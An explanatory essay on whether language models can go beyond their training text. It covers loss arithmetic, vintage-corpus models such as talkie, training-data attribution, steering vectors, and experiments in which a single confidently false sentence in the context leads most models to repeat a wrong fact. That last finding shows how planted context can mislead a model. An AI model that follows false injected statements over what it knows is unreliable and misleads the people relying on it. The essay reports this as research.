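# How far language models are tied to their training text, and how far their outputs can be steered

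## The argument that a model cannot leave its training text

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Software then draws one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the program again. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way. Developers first train the program to predict the next piece of text in an enormous quantity of writing, most of it by people, and then train it to answer questions and follow instructions.

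Some people argue that a language model can only rearrange what it learned from its training text, whatever developers do later. If so, prompts, edits to the model's internal activity and further training all have the same limit. Whether the limit is real depends on how training works, and a good deal on what "rearrange" means.

### How prediction makes a base model

Training starts from a pretraining corpus, a large body of mostly human-written text such as web pages, scientific papers and computer code. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, usually words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary. The model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to raise the probability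 of the token that actually came next in a passage from the corpus. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Four of them share a training corpus of 22 trillion tokens and a vocabulary of about 250,000. The team's own pipelines generated roughly 10 trillion of the corpus's tokens as synthetic text, such as worked mathematics and rewritten documents. "Human text" therefore only loosely describes what a new model is trained on, though the language models behind such pipelines themselves learned from people's writing.

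The quantity that training lowers is the cross-entropy loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. For a single context, write $p$ for the true frequencies of the possible next tokens and $q$ for the model's probabilities. The loss then splits in two:

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)}_{\text{entropy of the text}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

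The entropy depends only on the text, so no model can lower it. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the text's. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two are identical. The weights that minimise the loss are therefore exactly those that minimise the KL divergence, as *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states in a proposition.

Suppose the phrase "he ordered a cup of" continues with "coffee" 70 per cent of the time, "tea" 20 per cent and "soup" 10 per cent. A model that gives those probabilities has an average loss of 1.16 bits, which is the entropy. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a loss of 1.58 bits, and the extra 0.43 bits (before rounding) is the KL divergence. An overconfident model that gives "coffee" 98 per cent and the other two words 1 per cent each has an even higher loss, 2.01 bits. Training therefore favours a model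 that reproduces the proportions, including those of rare continuations.

Large base models have come close to matching the distribution of ordinary text. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured the loss of the base model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on web pages from August 2026 at 0.334 nats per byte (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They estimated the entropy of that text at about 0.317, with a plausible range from 0.260 to the model's own loss. KL divergence, the gap between the loss and the entropy, makes up about 5 per cent of the loss on the central estimate and 22 per cent at the low end of the range.

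A model can get the proportions right and still have a high loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a model could ignore the context, give every token its overall frequency in the language, and still be perfectly calibrated, meaning that tokens it rates at 70 per cent turn up 70 per cent of the time. Such a model would be useless, and to get a low loss, a model has to work out what the preceding text implies about the next token. The equation doesn't specify how it does that.

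### Where developers can intervene

A base model continues documents, so it may well follow a question with another question. Post-training turns it into an assistant through fine-tuning on chosen example texts and through reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high score. Many developers add a midtraining stage between pretraining and post-training, using more specialised material such as code and instructions. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes this stage as typically longer than fine-tuning and shorter than pretraining. For the open model family Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of midtraining and 45 billion of post-training, which makes post-training less than 1 per cent of the total.

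Broadly, steering is any deliberate change to what a trained model outputs. The simplest way is to change the prompt. Developers can also change the activations, the numbers that the network computes layer by layer between input and output. Patterns in these numbers, called representations, encode facts, concepts and traits. Adding a suitable list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations pushes the output towards a trait without changing the weights. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes how early versions derived this vector from the difference between the activations under two opposing prompts. Developers can also influence which token is chosen, for instance by raising or lowering token probabilities just before one is sampled. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the weights themselves. Developers can also alter the training text and train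 again, which is different because it happens before there is a model to steer.

### The argument and its sources

The case for a permanent limit joins these facts into a chain:

1. Training lowers the loss only by moving the model's probabilities towards those of human text.
2. A trained model therefore holds the content of that text, in roughly the proportions in which it occurs there.
3. Steering acts on what the model learned. A prompt selects part of it, a steering vector amplifies part of it, and fine-tuning shifts the balance.
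4. So steering can reweight that content, but can neither remove it nor add to it.

Not all writers who defend the early steps of the argument defend the last one. Bender, Gebru and colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They reasoned that a language pairs forms with meanings, that training data contain only the forms, and that a model therefore has no access to meaning. In their view, it is left "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability. They also warned of "value-lock", in which a model keeps repeating old attitudes because retraining is too expensive to do often. Bender said more plainly in Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021) that the training data supply the patterns and the model reproduces them in use.

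The paper by Bender and colleagues discussed BERT and GPT-3, which predate today's assistants, so it now counts more as history than as evidence. They also allowed that fine-tuning on carefully curated text might capture newer ways of speaking, so they did not call steering futile.

Four years later, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) published a more careful version of the argument in *Science*. Their paper, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, groups large models with print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price compresses what many buyers and sellers know into one number and loses most of the detail. A large model does something similar to its corpus, so they call it a "lossy JPEG", after the image format that discards detail to save space. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with the thousands of people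 who wrote such letters before. Farrell and colleagues accept that models can produce something new by transforming and recombining what they absorbed, and might expose patterns that no single person had noticed.

The claimed limit is statistical. A model built to reproduce text well on average will be most accurate in situations that are common in its training data, and least accurate in rare or new ones. This seems right as a tendency, but it only describes relative accuracy, so a model could do worst on new problems and still solve most of them.

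The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the four, states the argument technically in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). Shalizi describes models as probability distributions that training fits to a corpus, and prompting as conditioning, so that the output is a sample of what would follow the prompt in text of that kind. But Shalizi gives up step 4 in a footnote, which says that developers can deliberately "tilt" the distribution away from the corpus and that reinforcement learning from human feedback already aims at this to some extent. Farrell and Shalizi's newest restatement, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, keeps the trade-off between common and rare situations and adds that there may be no sign when a model has moved into the rare ones.

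### Three meanings of "tied"

People who say that a model is tied to its training text can mean quite different things. The most literal meaning is that the model copies passages. Models do memorise some text, but copying cannot explain all of their output, and careful defenders of the claim do not say it does. Shalizi stresses that models smooth over their data by treating different-looking contexts as similar, which lets them respond sensibly to prompts that appear nowhere in the corpus.

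A stronger version of the argument is that the model follows the frequencies of its training text. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that a model outputs "Neil Armstrong" because that is the most common completion of the sentence in its training data. The loss equation implies something close to this for a phrase that recurs thousands of times. But most long contexts occur once or never, so the model has no frequencies to follow. It has to generalise from other contexts, and its output depends on how it does so.

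Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tried to separate the effects of surface frequency and meaning. They gave models a list of letter pairs that are very rare in English. One prompt showed the list but asked for an ordinary English story; another presented the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models only echoed the prompt, both versions should have produced similar amounts of the rare pairs. Across 50 outputs per condition, the median share of rare pairs in GPT-4o's text was 0.2 per cent for the English story and 57 per cent for the invented language. OLMo and Qwen, two open models, showed gaps of the same order.

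The only base model tested, a Llama, showed almost no change. Its median in the invented language was 0.04 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from its result for the English story. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against surface frequency as an explanation of post-trained models, but it leaves unclear how much of the ability comes from prediction alone. Zimmerman and colleagues also grant that everything their models did was pattern matching if "pattern" can mean a pattern at any level of abstraction.

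That concession leads to the loosest meaning of "tied": the model builds everything it writes from concepts it learned from the text. A story in an invented language still uses the concepts of a word and a story. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives evidence for this reading from inside the models. It reports that sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into separate features, usually still work on a post-trained model when they were built on its base model. Post-training therefore seems largely to reuse existing representations. But a model tied in this way can still produce a great deal that is new, as a writer can with a fixed alphabet, and this sort of tie gives little support to the idea that steering is weak.

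### What good prediction requires

The main objection to the argument is that step 2 does not follow from step 1. Text contains the results of procedures, and learning the procedure is often the most efficient way to predict the results. Marks and colleagues give the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue correctly only if it knows how to multiply. A stronger example would use larger numbers, since there are only 81,000 products of a three-digit and a two-digit number and a large model might memorise them. There are 810 billion products of two six-digit numbers, which is too many to memorise. Similarly, a model needs the rules of chess to predict the next move across varied games. Once a model has learned a procedure, it can apply that procedure to inputs that no one ever wrote down.

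Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that the opposing view confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic is still doing arithmetic. Similarly, training selects a network for prediction, but the result can be any mechanism that predicts well. For example, a model has to predict where each line ends in fixed-width text. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude tracks its position in the line as a point on a helix in a six-dimensional space, which it rotates to make comparisons. This is not a table of which tokens tend to follow which. However, the example shows less than the multiplication case, because an intricate mechanism can still work only on the kinds of text that produced it.

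Linguists have debated a version of this argument. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) calls it the "String Statistics Strawman": the inference that because language models train on strings, they capture only the statistics of strings. The conclusion does not follow, even if we accept both that models train on strings and the old proof that surface statistics cannot characterise a language.

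Other critics do not dispute step 2 but object to step 3, because some steering brings in information from outside the text. In the reinforcement learning that the K2 Team describe, the model acts in an environment such as a software sandbox or a search engine, and a verifier scores each attempt on whether it worked, regardless of whether a person ever wrote anything like it.

Defenders of step 3 can answer that post-training changes a model only slightly. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compared 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models and found a median KL divergence of 0.40 bits per byte. Storing a model's weights at 8-bit precision produced a similar divergence, 0.44, while the divergence between two models of different types was 2.2. But the comparison used ordinary documents from a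 standard corpus. A fine-tuned model might predict the text of a web page much as before but respond quite differently to a user's question, and an average over documents would barely reflect that change.

Another objection to step 4 needs no experiment. The last operation in the network gives every token some probability above zero, so a large enough reweighting can make any text likely. Multiplying the odds of "soup" by 36 raises its probability from 10 per cent to 80. If every token in a hundred-token passage starts at 10 per cent, the same change to each raises the probability of the whole passage from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. "Only reweighting" therefore does not limit which strings a model can produce. Step 4 is meaningful only as a claim that steering cannot give a model a concept or ability it did not learn from the text, or remove one that it did.

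Put that way, the claim can be tested. The most direct test is to vary the training text, as researchers have done by training models only on writing from before a chosen date.

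## What changes when the training text changes

The best-controlled experiment of this kind compares talkie, a language model with 13 billion weights, with a "modern twin". In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They trained the twin on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Both models have the same architecture and were trained with the same amount of computation, so apart from chance variation between training runs, any difference in what they can do comes from the text.

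However, the two bodies of text differ in quality as well as date. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so character-recognition software had to transcribe talkie's corpus from printed pages, and it often did so badly. In controlled tests, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Talkie's weaknesses therefore come partly from poor transcription, not only from the absence of later history.

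### What the models know

On average, talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests. The two perform similarly on core language understanding and numeracy, but talkie is clearly behind on knowledge. Many of the knowledge questions concern things that did not exist in 1930, and when Levine and colleagues removed those questions, the gap shrank by roughly half. They suspect that poor transcription and a different mix of subjects explain much of the remaining gap.

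The gap between talkie and its modern twin reverses on questions from talkie's own period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 866 questions drawn from 187 English texts of 1831 to 1930, such as diaries, textbooks and trial records. An open model gets a question right if it gives the authentic answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie's base model did so on 44 per cent of the knowledge and inference questions, and its modern twin on 34 per cent. Each model does better than the other on questions about the world its own corpus describes, so a standard test written today is not a neutral measure of how much either has learned.

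Levine and colleagues also measured how improbable later history is to talkie. They took short descriptions of nearly 5,000 dated events from the *New York Times*'s "On This Day" feature and computed the "surprisingness" of each, which is talkie's loss on the description in bits per byte. An extra 0.1 bits per byte makes a 100-byte description about a thousand times less probable. Average surprisingness rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

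This result alone is ambiguous, because descriptions of recent events might be harder for any model to predict. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7 billion weights, on text from 1700 to 1913, and ran a similar test on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. For three vintage models, surprisingness began to climb around each model's cutoff date, but for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, it stayed flat and fell slightly for recent decades. The climb therefore occurs because the vintage models' training text lacks later material.

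A model might assign an event a low probability and still answer questions about it correctly. So Luo and colleagues also described 1,744 events to each vintage model and asked for the year and an explanation. The chat version of talkie gave the right year and some correct detail for 34.5 per cent of the events before its cutoff and for none of those after it. When Luo and colleagues counted answers with correct detail regardless of the year given, the figures were 53.3 per cent before the cutoff and 0.9 per cent after it.

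The base version of talkie scored only 2.9 per cent on the same early events under the strict standard. Post-training on material from old reference books may have taught the chat version some history, but is unlikely to have taught it a third of the list. The base model had probably already learned most of these facts but rarely produced them when given a question to continue. If so, testing a base model can understate what it learned from its corpus by a factor of ten.

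### Leaks and modern habits

Keeping later material out of a historical corpus is hard. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws, though it dated the Agricultural Adjustment Act to 1935, two years late. The 13-billion-weight version also has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues filtered the corpus with a classifier that looks for anachronistic phrases, but the classifier missed some later material. Such material can enter through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books.

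Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their model, which has a 1913 cutoff, to a cataloguing convention. A library may date a journal by the year the series began, so a volume from decades later can be mistaken for text from before 1913. This is how text about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 got into the training data. Leaked documents are presumably a tiny share of a filtered corpus, which suggests that a model can learn a fact from very little text.

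Post-training exposed talkie to more modern influence. To make it conversational without modern chat data, Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned it on question-and-answer pairs from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge for reinforcement learning. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five. A last round of fine-tuning used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After reinforcement learning, an earlier version with 7 billion weights answered in listicles, the list-style articles of modern websites.

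This is a small counterexample to the idea that a model's style comes only from its own pretraining corpus. The judge that rewarded the lists had learned from modern text, so the habit still comes indirectly from people's writing, but not from the text talkie trained on.

Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern models out of the answers in their fine-tuning data. Each answer could use only words from a source passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the". They then compared TypewriterLM, fine-tuned on this data, with GPT-1900, a vintage model that learned to chat from freely written modern answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the version of TypewriterLM trained on about a thousand of these examples won 46.5 per cent of the comparisons. TypewriterLM is about twice the size of GPT-1900, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fine-tuning method.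 But it suggests that a model can learn to be a passable assistant from answers drawn from old text alone.

### Copying and frequency

In the most literal sense, a model is tied to its training text if it copies passages from it. Underwood and colleagues tested for this when they checked whether any model had memorised the books behind their questions. They took 60 passages of about a hundred words from 16 of the books and blanked out an invented or obscure name in each. They then asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and two open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 72B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, to fill in the names. None of the 240 answers was correct.

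This zero applies only to obscure books. Underwood and colleagues had left out famous authors because earlier research found that models memorise most from books that are often quoted online. Some of the 16 books may also have been missing from the models' training data. Even so, GPT-5.4 scored about 90 per cent on questions that asked for missing phrases and sentences from the wider collection, and recitation does not explain that score well.

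The claim that models follow the frequencies of their training text has better support. In the classic study, *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023), GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was improbable, although the decoding procedure was the same. GPT-4 is long out of date, but tests on newer models still find that unfamiliar wording lowers accuracy.

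One such test uses HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible of four endings to an everyday scene. Luo and colleagues had Claude rewrite 2,048 of its questions in old-fashioned prose, aiming to keep the difficulty the same. Someone baking cookies, for example, might now be "baking biscuits at the hearth". Qwen3-4B, a modern base model, scored 66 per cent on the original questions and 54 per cent on the rewritten ones. TypewriterLM rose from 36 to 40 per cent, and talkie hardly changed, from 51 to 52. Qwen still beat TypewriterLM, a larger model, in TypewriterLM's own style. Familiarity with the wording therefore affects performance on this test, but it clearly doesn't explain all of it.

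The probability scores in *Chronologic* show a stronger effect. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model gave the authentic answer a higher score than all the alternatives. For some questions the answer is a missing phrase or sentence, and for others it is a passage that a particular kind of writer might have produced.

| Model | Missing text | Period passages |
|---|---|---|
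| talkie, base model | 39.5 | 24.9 |
| Modern twin of talkie | 18.2 | 13.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2 | 14.9 |

Models that learned mainly from recent text can score below chance on these questions, because they assign a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern prose than to the right answer in old prose. But the last row is evidence that further training can change these frequencies. Fine-tuning on period text brought Qwen close to talkie on missing text, even though Qwen had trained on modern writing first. It helped much less with whole passages, and on questions of knowledge and inference Qwen's score fell from 37.0 to 34.4.

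Probability scores measure what a model is likely to write by default. When Underwood and colleagues had models write their own answers, the ranking reversed. GPT-6 Astra, a recent reasoning model, scored 93 on missing text and 96 on knowledge and inference, while the chat version of talkie scored 6 and 23. GPT-6 Astra is a far stronger model overall, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the corpus, but it does show that a model can produce a lot of period-appropriate text without being trained mostly on text from that period.

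A classifier estimated when each answer seemed to have been written. On average, talkie's answers were dated about 13 years too late, compared with 4 years for GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model instructed to write as if in 1884. Underwood and colleagues point out that publishers produced more books towards the end of the period, so talkie's corpus probably contains more text from those years too. If that is the reason, talkie's late dates reflect the frequencies in its training text.

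Writing whole passages remains the hardest task for recent reasoning models. GPT-5.6 had the best score on these questions, 71.7, on a scale where authentic passages average 90. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 26. The newer models tend to exaggerate period features, using "thee" and "thou" where no one would have and making women excessively pious. They can often detect such faults afterwards. When Underwood and colleagues paired reasoning models' own low-scoring answers with authentic ones, the models picked the authentic answer 71 to 84 per cent of the time.

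Fine-tuning on period text can remove much of the pastiche. A second classifier, which separates authentic historical prose from machine-written imitations, gave GPT-4.1 a score of 12 before this fine-tuning and 88 after it, but the model's score on missing text fell from 66 to 39. The same classifier gave both versions of talkie about 32, even though the base version was trained without a modern judge. Modern training text and modern post-training therefore can't be the only things that make machine prose recognisable.

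### Whose opinions a corpus carries

The vintage models reflect fairly well what was known at the date of their training text. Opinion is harder to tie to a date, because a large corpus contains writers who disagree. One *Chronologic* question is about how central the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay was to Western education in India. A government commission in 1882 credited him with a decisive role, but the nationalist historian Baman Das Basu wrote in 1922 that Indians themselves had introduced Western education well before Macaulay's famous minute on the subject. A model trained only on text from before 1931 could have learned from both.

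Underwood and colleagues therefore attach a description of the writer or the source to every question. When they shuffled these descriptions, so that GPT-5.4 saw each question with the wrong one, its score on written passages fell from 68 to 54. The training text supplies a range of views, some more common than others, and the prompt strongly influences which one the model expresses.

The corpus still affects which views a model produces most readily. This probably explains part of the gap between talkie and its twin on period passages, where talkie scored 24.9 per cent and the twin 13.6. But the score doesn't separate viewpoint from style, so a model could favour the authentic passage for its phrasing alone.

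The range of views is also narrower than the population's, since it depends on who got published and which libraries kept the books. A collection from Harvard's library makes up almost 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's corpus, and Luo and colleagues describe the result as one possible worldview from 1913. They add that later social values could have leaked in unnoticed. A slightly modern attitude to marriage is harder to spot than a reference to the Civil Rights Act, because it can't easily be dated.

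### Tracing an ability to its documents

Comparing whole corpora cannot show which documents an ability came from. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, looked for an answer in OLMo3-7B, whose full training corpus is public. They used training-data attribution, which estimates how a training step on one document would change the model's loss on a test question. Write $L(d)$ for the loss on the document, $L(q)$ for the loss on the question and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Training on the document moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(d)$, which changes the loss on the question by approximately

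$$\Delta L(q) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L(d)\cdot\nabla L(q).$$

The step lowers the loss on the question if the two gradients point in similar directions, which makes their product positive, and raises it if they point in opposite directions. Matlin and colleagues used a variant that compresses the gradients to make the comparison feasible for millions of documents.

Scores for single documents are too noisy to interpret, so the researchers sorted 5.68 million documents into 576 bins, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and averaged the scores within each bin. They did this for four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA covers everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge covers school science problems that need some reasoning. The other two are the social science section and the science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) section of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

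Matlin and colleagues report that SocialIQA's profile across the bins had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.22 with the other three profiles, which had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. Writing about literature and social life helped on SocialIQA, as did formats such as customer support and question-and-answer forums. Documentation and technical writing helped more on the other tests. Knowledge of social science drew on much the same bins as STEM did, so the split is not between social and scientific subjects. Ai2, the institute that developed the model, calls this split "less intuitive" in *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026).

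The strongest bin for SocialIQA was customer-support pages about literature. It scored 16 standard deviations above the average bin for SocialIQA, but below average for each of the other tests. The researchers sampled up to 10,000 documents from every bin, although the largest bin in the corpus is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest. The scores therefore compare typical documents from each bin, so a small bin can score very high and still have contributed little to the model's training.

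A helpful gradient also doesn't prove that the model's performance depended on the document. To test this, Matlin and colleagues trained the base model to "unlearn" selected documents and measured how much its accuracy fell. Within each topic, they compared unlearning the most influential documents with unlearning random ones. On SocialIQA, unlearning the influential documents lowered accuracy by a median of 1.6 percentage points more, a small but statistically clear difference. The difference was 0.20 points for STEM knowledge, with a confidence interval that included zero, and 0.17 points for social-science knowledge, which was not significant. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the random documents lowered accuracy slightly more.

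So the check supports the map for social reasoning but not for science reasoning, the other half of the main comparison. Unlearning is also only a substitute for the better experiment, pretraining the model again without those documents. Even the clear effect is under two points, so social reasoning probably doesn't depend on any small set of texts, which matters to anyone who hopes to change a model's conduct by editing its training text.

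### A skill with no examples in the text

talkie also allows an unusually clean test of whether a model can go beyond its text. With a modern model it is hard to rule out that the test questions, or something very like them, were in the training data. talkie's corpus ends before the digital computer, so it should contain no computer programs at all.

Levine and colleagues tested pairs of vintage and modern models of increasing scale on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. A problem counted as solved if at least one of a model's 100 attempts was correct. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, whose training data included code, but improved slowly and steadily with scale. All of the vintage models' correct answers were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small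 edits to an example in the prompt.

In one of these problems, the prompt gives a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the task is to write the decoder. talkie reproduced the encoder with the plus sign changed to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may well be right, but the correct answer was one character away from text already in the prompt, and with 100 attempts a lucky edit could also have found it. It would help to know how often talkie changed that sign and how often it changed something else.

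If talkie's success was not luck, it fits the loosest meaning of "tied", in which a model builds new things from concepts it learned. Text from before 1931 contains ciphers, algebra and the idea of undoing an operation, and talkie had to combine these with the Python notation in the prompt. This is generalisation beyond the corpus, though not very far.

A larger vintage model might learn to do more. Levine and colleagues planned to release one at the level of GPT-3 in summer 2026, and estimated that well over a trillion tokens of historical text are available, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described the 13-billion-weight talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. Talkie's Python results are best read as a lower limit on what a model can learn to do from old text, because talkie is small by current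 standards and many of its training pages were barely legible.

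## Steering with instructions and context

Users can steer a model without access to its weights by changing the text it continues, as *Chronologic* showed with shuffled descriptions of writers. How far they can steer it depends on how strongly a few sentences of context affect its output, compared with what it learned from trillions of tokens.

### A prompt as evidence

A pretraining corpus mixes novels, manuals, court records, forum posts and much else, so a model has to infer from the text so far what kind of document it is continuing. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, formalise this by treating the model as a mixture of text sources:

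$$P = \sum_i w_i P_i$$

Here $P_i$ is the distribution of text from source $i$, and the weight $w_i$ is that source's prior, its share before the model has read anything. Reading a prompt $s$ changes the weights by Bayes' rule. For two sources, A and B, the odds become

$$\frac{P(A\mid s)}{P(B\mid s)} \;=\; \frac{w_A}{w_B}\times\frac{P_A(s)}{P_B(s)}.$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the prompt is in source A than in source B. Each new sentence multiplies the odds by its own ratio, so the logarithms of the ratios add.

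Suppose period letters have a prior weight of 0.1 per cent (odds of 1 to 999), and each sentence of the prompt is about 2.72 times as probable in a period letter as in other text, a difference of one nat. After three such sentences, the weight on period letters is 2 per cent. After five it is 13 per cent, after seven 52 per cent and after ten 96 per cent. Even odds take about seven sentences because the natural logarithm of 999 is 6.9. With a prior of one in a million, even odds would take about 14 sentences, so a very rare source can still be easy to reach. Real sentences vary a lot. "I remain, Sir, your obedient servant" might be worth several nats, and "It rained on Tuesday" almost nothing.

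In this picture a prompt only selects among sources, as step 3 of the argument for a permanent limit claims. If a source has a weight of zero, no amount of evidence in the prompt can raise it. But a source can be broader than "period letters". If the source is "documents that define a term and then use it as defined", the prompt can supply content that no training document had. The stories in an invented language fit this description. So prompts may well only select from what a model learned, but that doesn't limit its outputs to content from the training text.

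### When the context contradicts a learned fact

A harder test of steering is to give a model a false statement about something it already knows. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film, each preceded by a sentence that confidently stated a wrong answer. The questions were divided into three equal groups by how many views the subject's Wikipedia page gets, a rough proxy for how often the fact occurs in training text.

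In one condition, the model saw only the false sentence and the question. In another, it first answered the question itself and then read the false sentence as a new source that contradicted its answer. In a third test, on 100 of the questions, the model was told either to use only the document or, because the document might contain errors, to use only its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer about the most-viewed subjects, in per cent.

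| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7 | 71.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7 | 71.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 94.5 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0 | 43.4 | 39.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | 53.8 | 27.3 |

When the context contained only the false sentence, every model except Llama almost always gave the false answer, however famous the subject. Llama rejected the false answer mostly on questions it could already answer correctly, and occasionally when the false answer was absurd. For example, one sentence named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

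A subject's fame mattered more once the models had committed to an answer. Claude gave the false answer 95 per cent of the time for the least-viewed subjects and 72 per cent for the most-viewed. Across the five models, each unit increase in the logarithm of page views lowered the odds of following the false sentence by 31 to 40 per cent, although the effect for Gemini was not robust. This is roughly what the mixture arithmetic predicts if common facts have larger priors. DeepSeek gave neither answer in about a quarter of these trials, so a low rate of following the document doesn't mean that it kept to its own answer the rest of the time.

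The instruction had the largest effect. When the models were told to use only the document, all five gave the false answer whenever they gave either the true or the false one. When they were told to use their own knowledge, with the same sentence still in the context, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6 per cent of the time across all 100 questions, and DeepSeek 71 per cent.

Ignorance of the facts explains part of Llama's compliance with the false sentences, but very little of GPT-5.5's or Claude's. Without any document, the models answered between 40 per cent (DeepSeek) and 62 per cent (GPT-5.5) of the questions correctly, so in many cases there was no correct answer for the false sentence to override. However, in a variant where the prompt merely told the model what it had said earlier, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence on 98 per cent of the questions it had originally got right, the same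 rate as for those it had got wrong. Claude's rates were 93 per cent for questions it had got right and 95 per cent for those it had got wrong, while Llama's were 57 and 83 per cent.

So one sentence can almost completely override a learned fact in a model's output. It clearly doesn't erase the fact, since GPT-5.5 and Claude usually answered from their own knowledge again when the instruction changed.

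The separation is less clean with longer passages. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) first identified claims that each of six models consistently made, then gave the model passages that agreed with a claim, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If a model consistently said that boulders thrown up by an asteroid impact had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage might attribute them to the planet's gravity and an absurd one to a dance party. The study also varied the task, asking the model to copy a sentence from the passage, to answer from the passage alone, or to answer from what it had learned in training.

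Contradictions hardly affected copying. When GPT-5.2 was supposed to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2 per cent with an agreeing passage, 33.7 per cent with a plausible contradiction, and 71.8 per cent with an absurd one. Its own knowledge also affected its answers when it was supposed to use only the passage, and it scored about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on agreeing ones.

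The studies used different models and materials, which may explain why these results differ so much from GPT-5.5's 6 per cent. Jeripity Venkata used a single sentence without supporting detail and warned that it might be wrong, whereas Sun and colleagues took their plausible passages from real, fact-checked sources. A detailed, believable passage is presumably stronger evidence. Sun and colleagues also varied the strength of their instructions, which changed the overall scores, but the differences between types of passage remained.

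One of their findings fits the mixture model badly. Repeating a passage raised the models' reliance on it about as much as adding an explanation of the same length, or more. An ideal Bayesian reader should learn very little from an exact repeat, because the second copy is easy to predict from the first. Mixture arithmetic is therefore a useful but inexact guide to how context works in these models.

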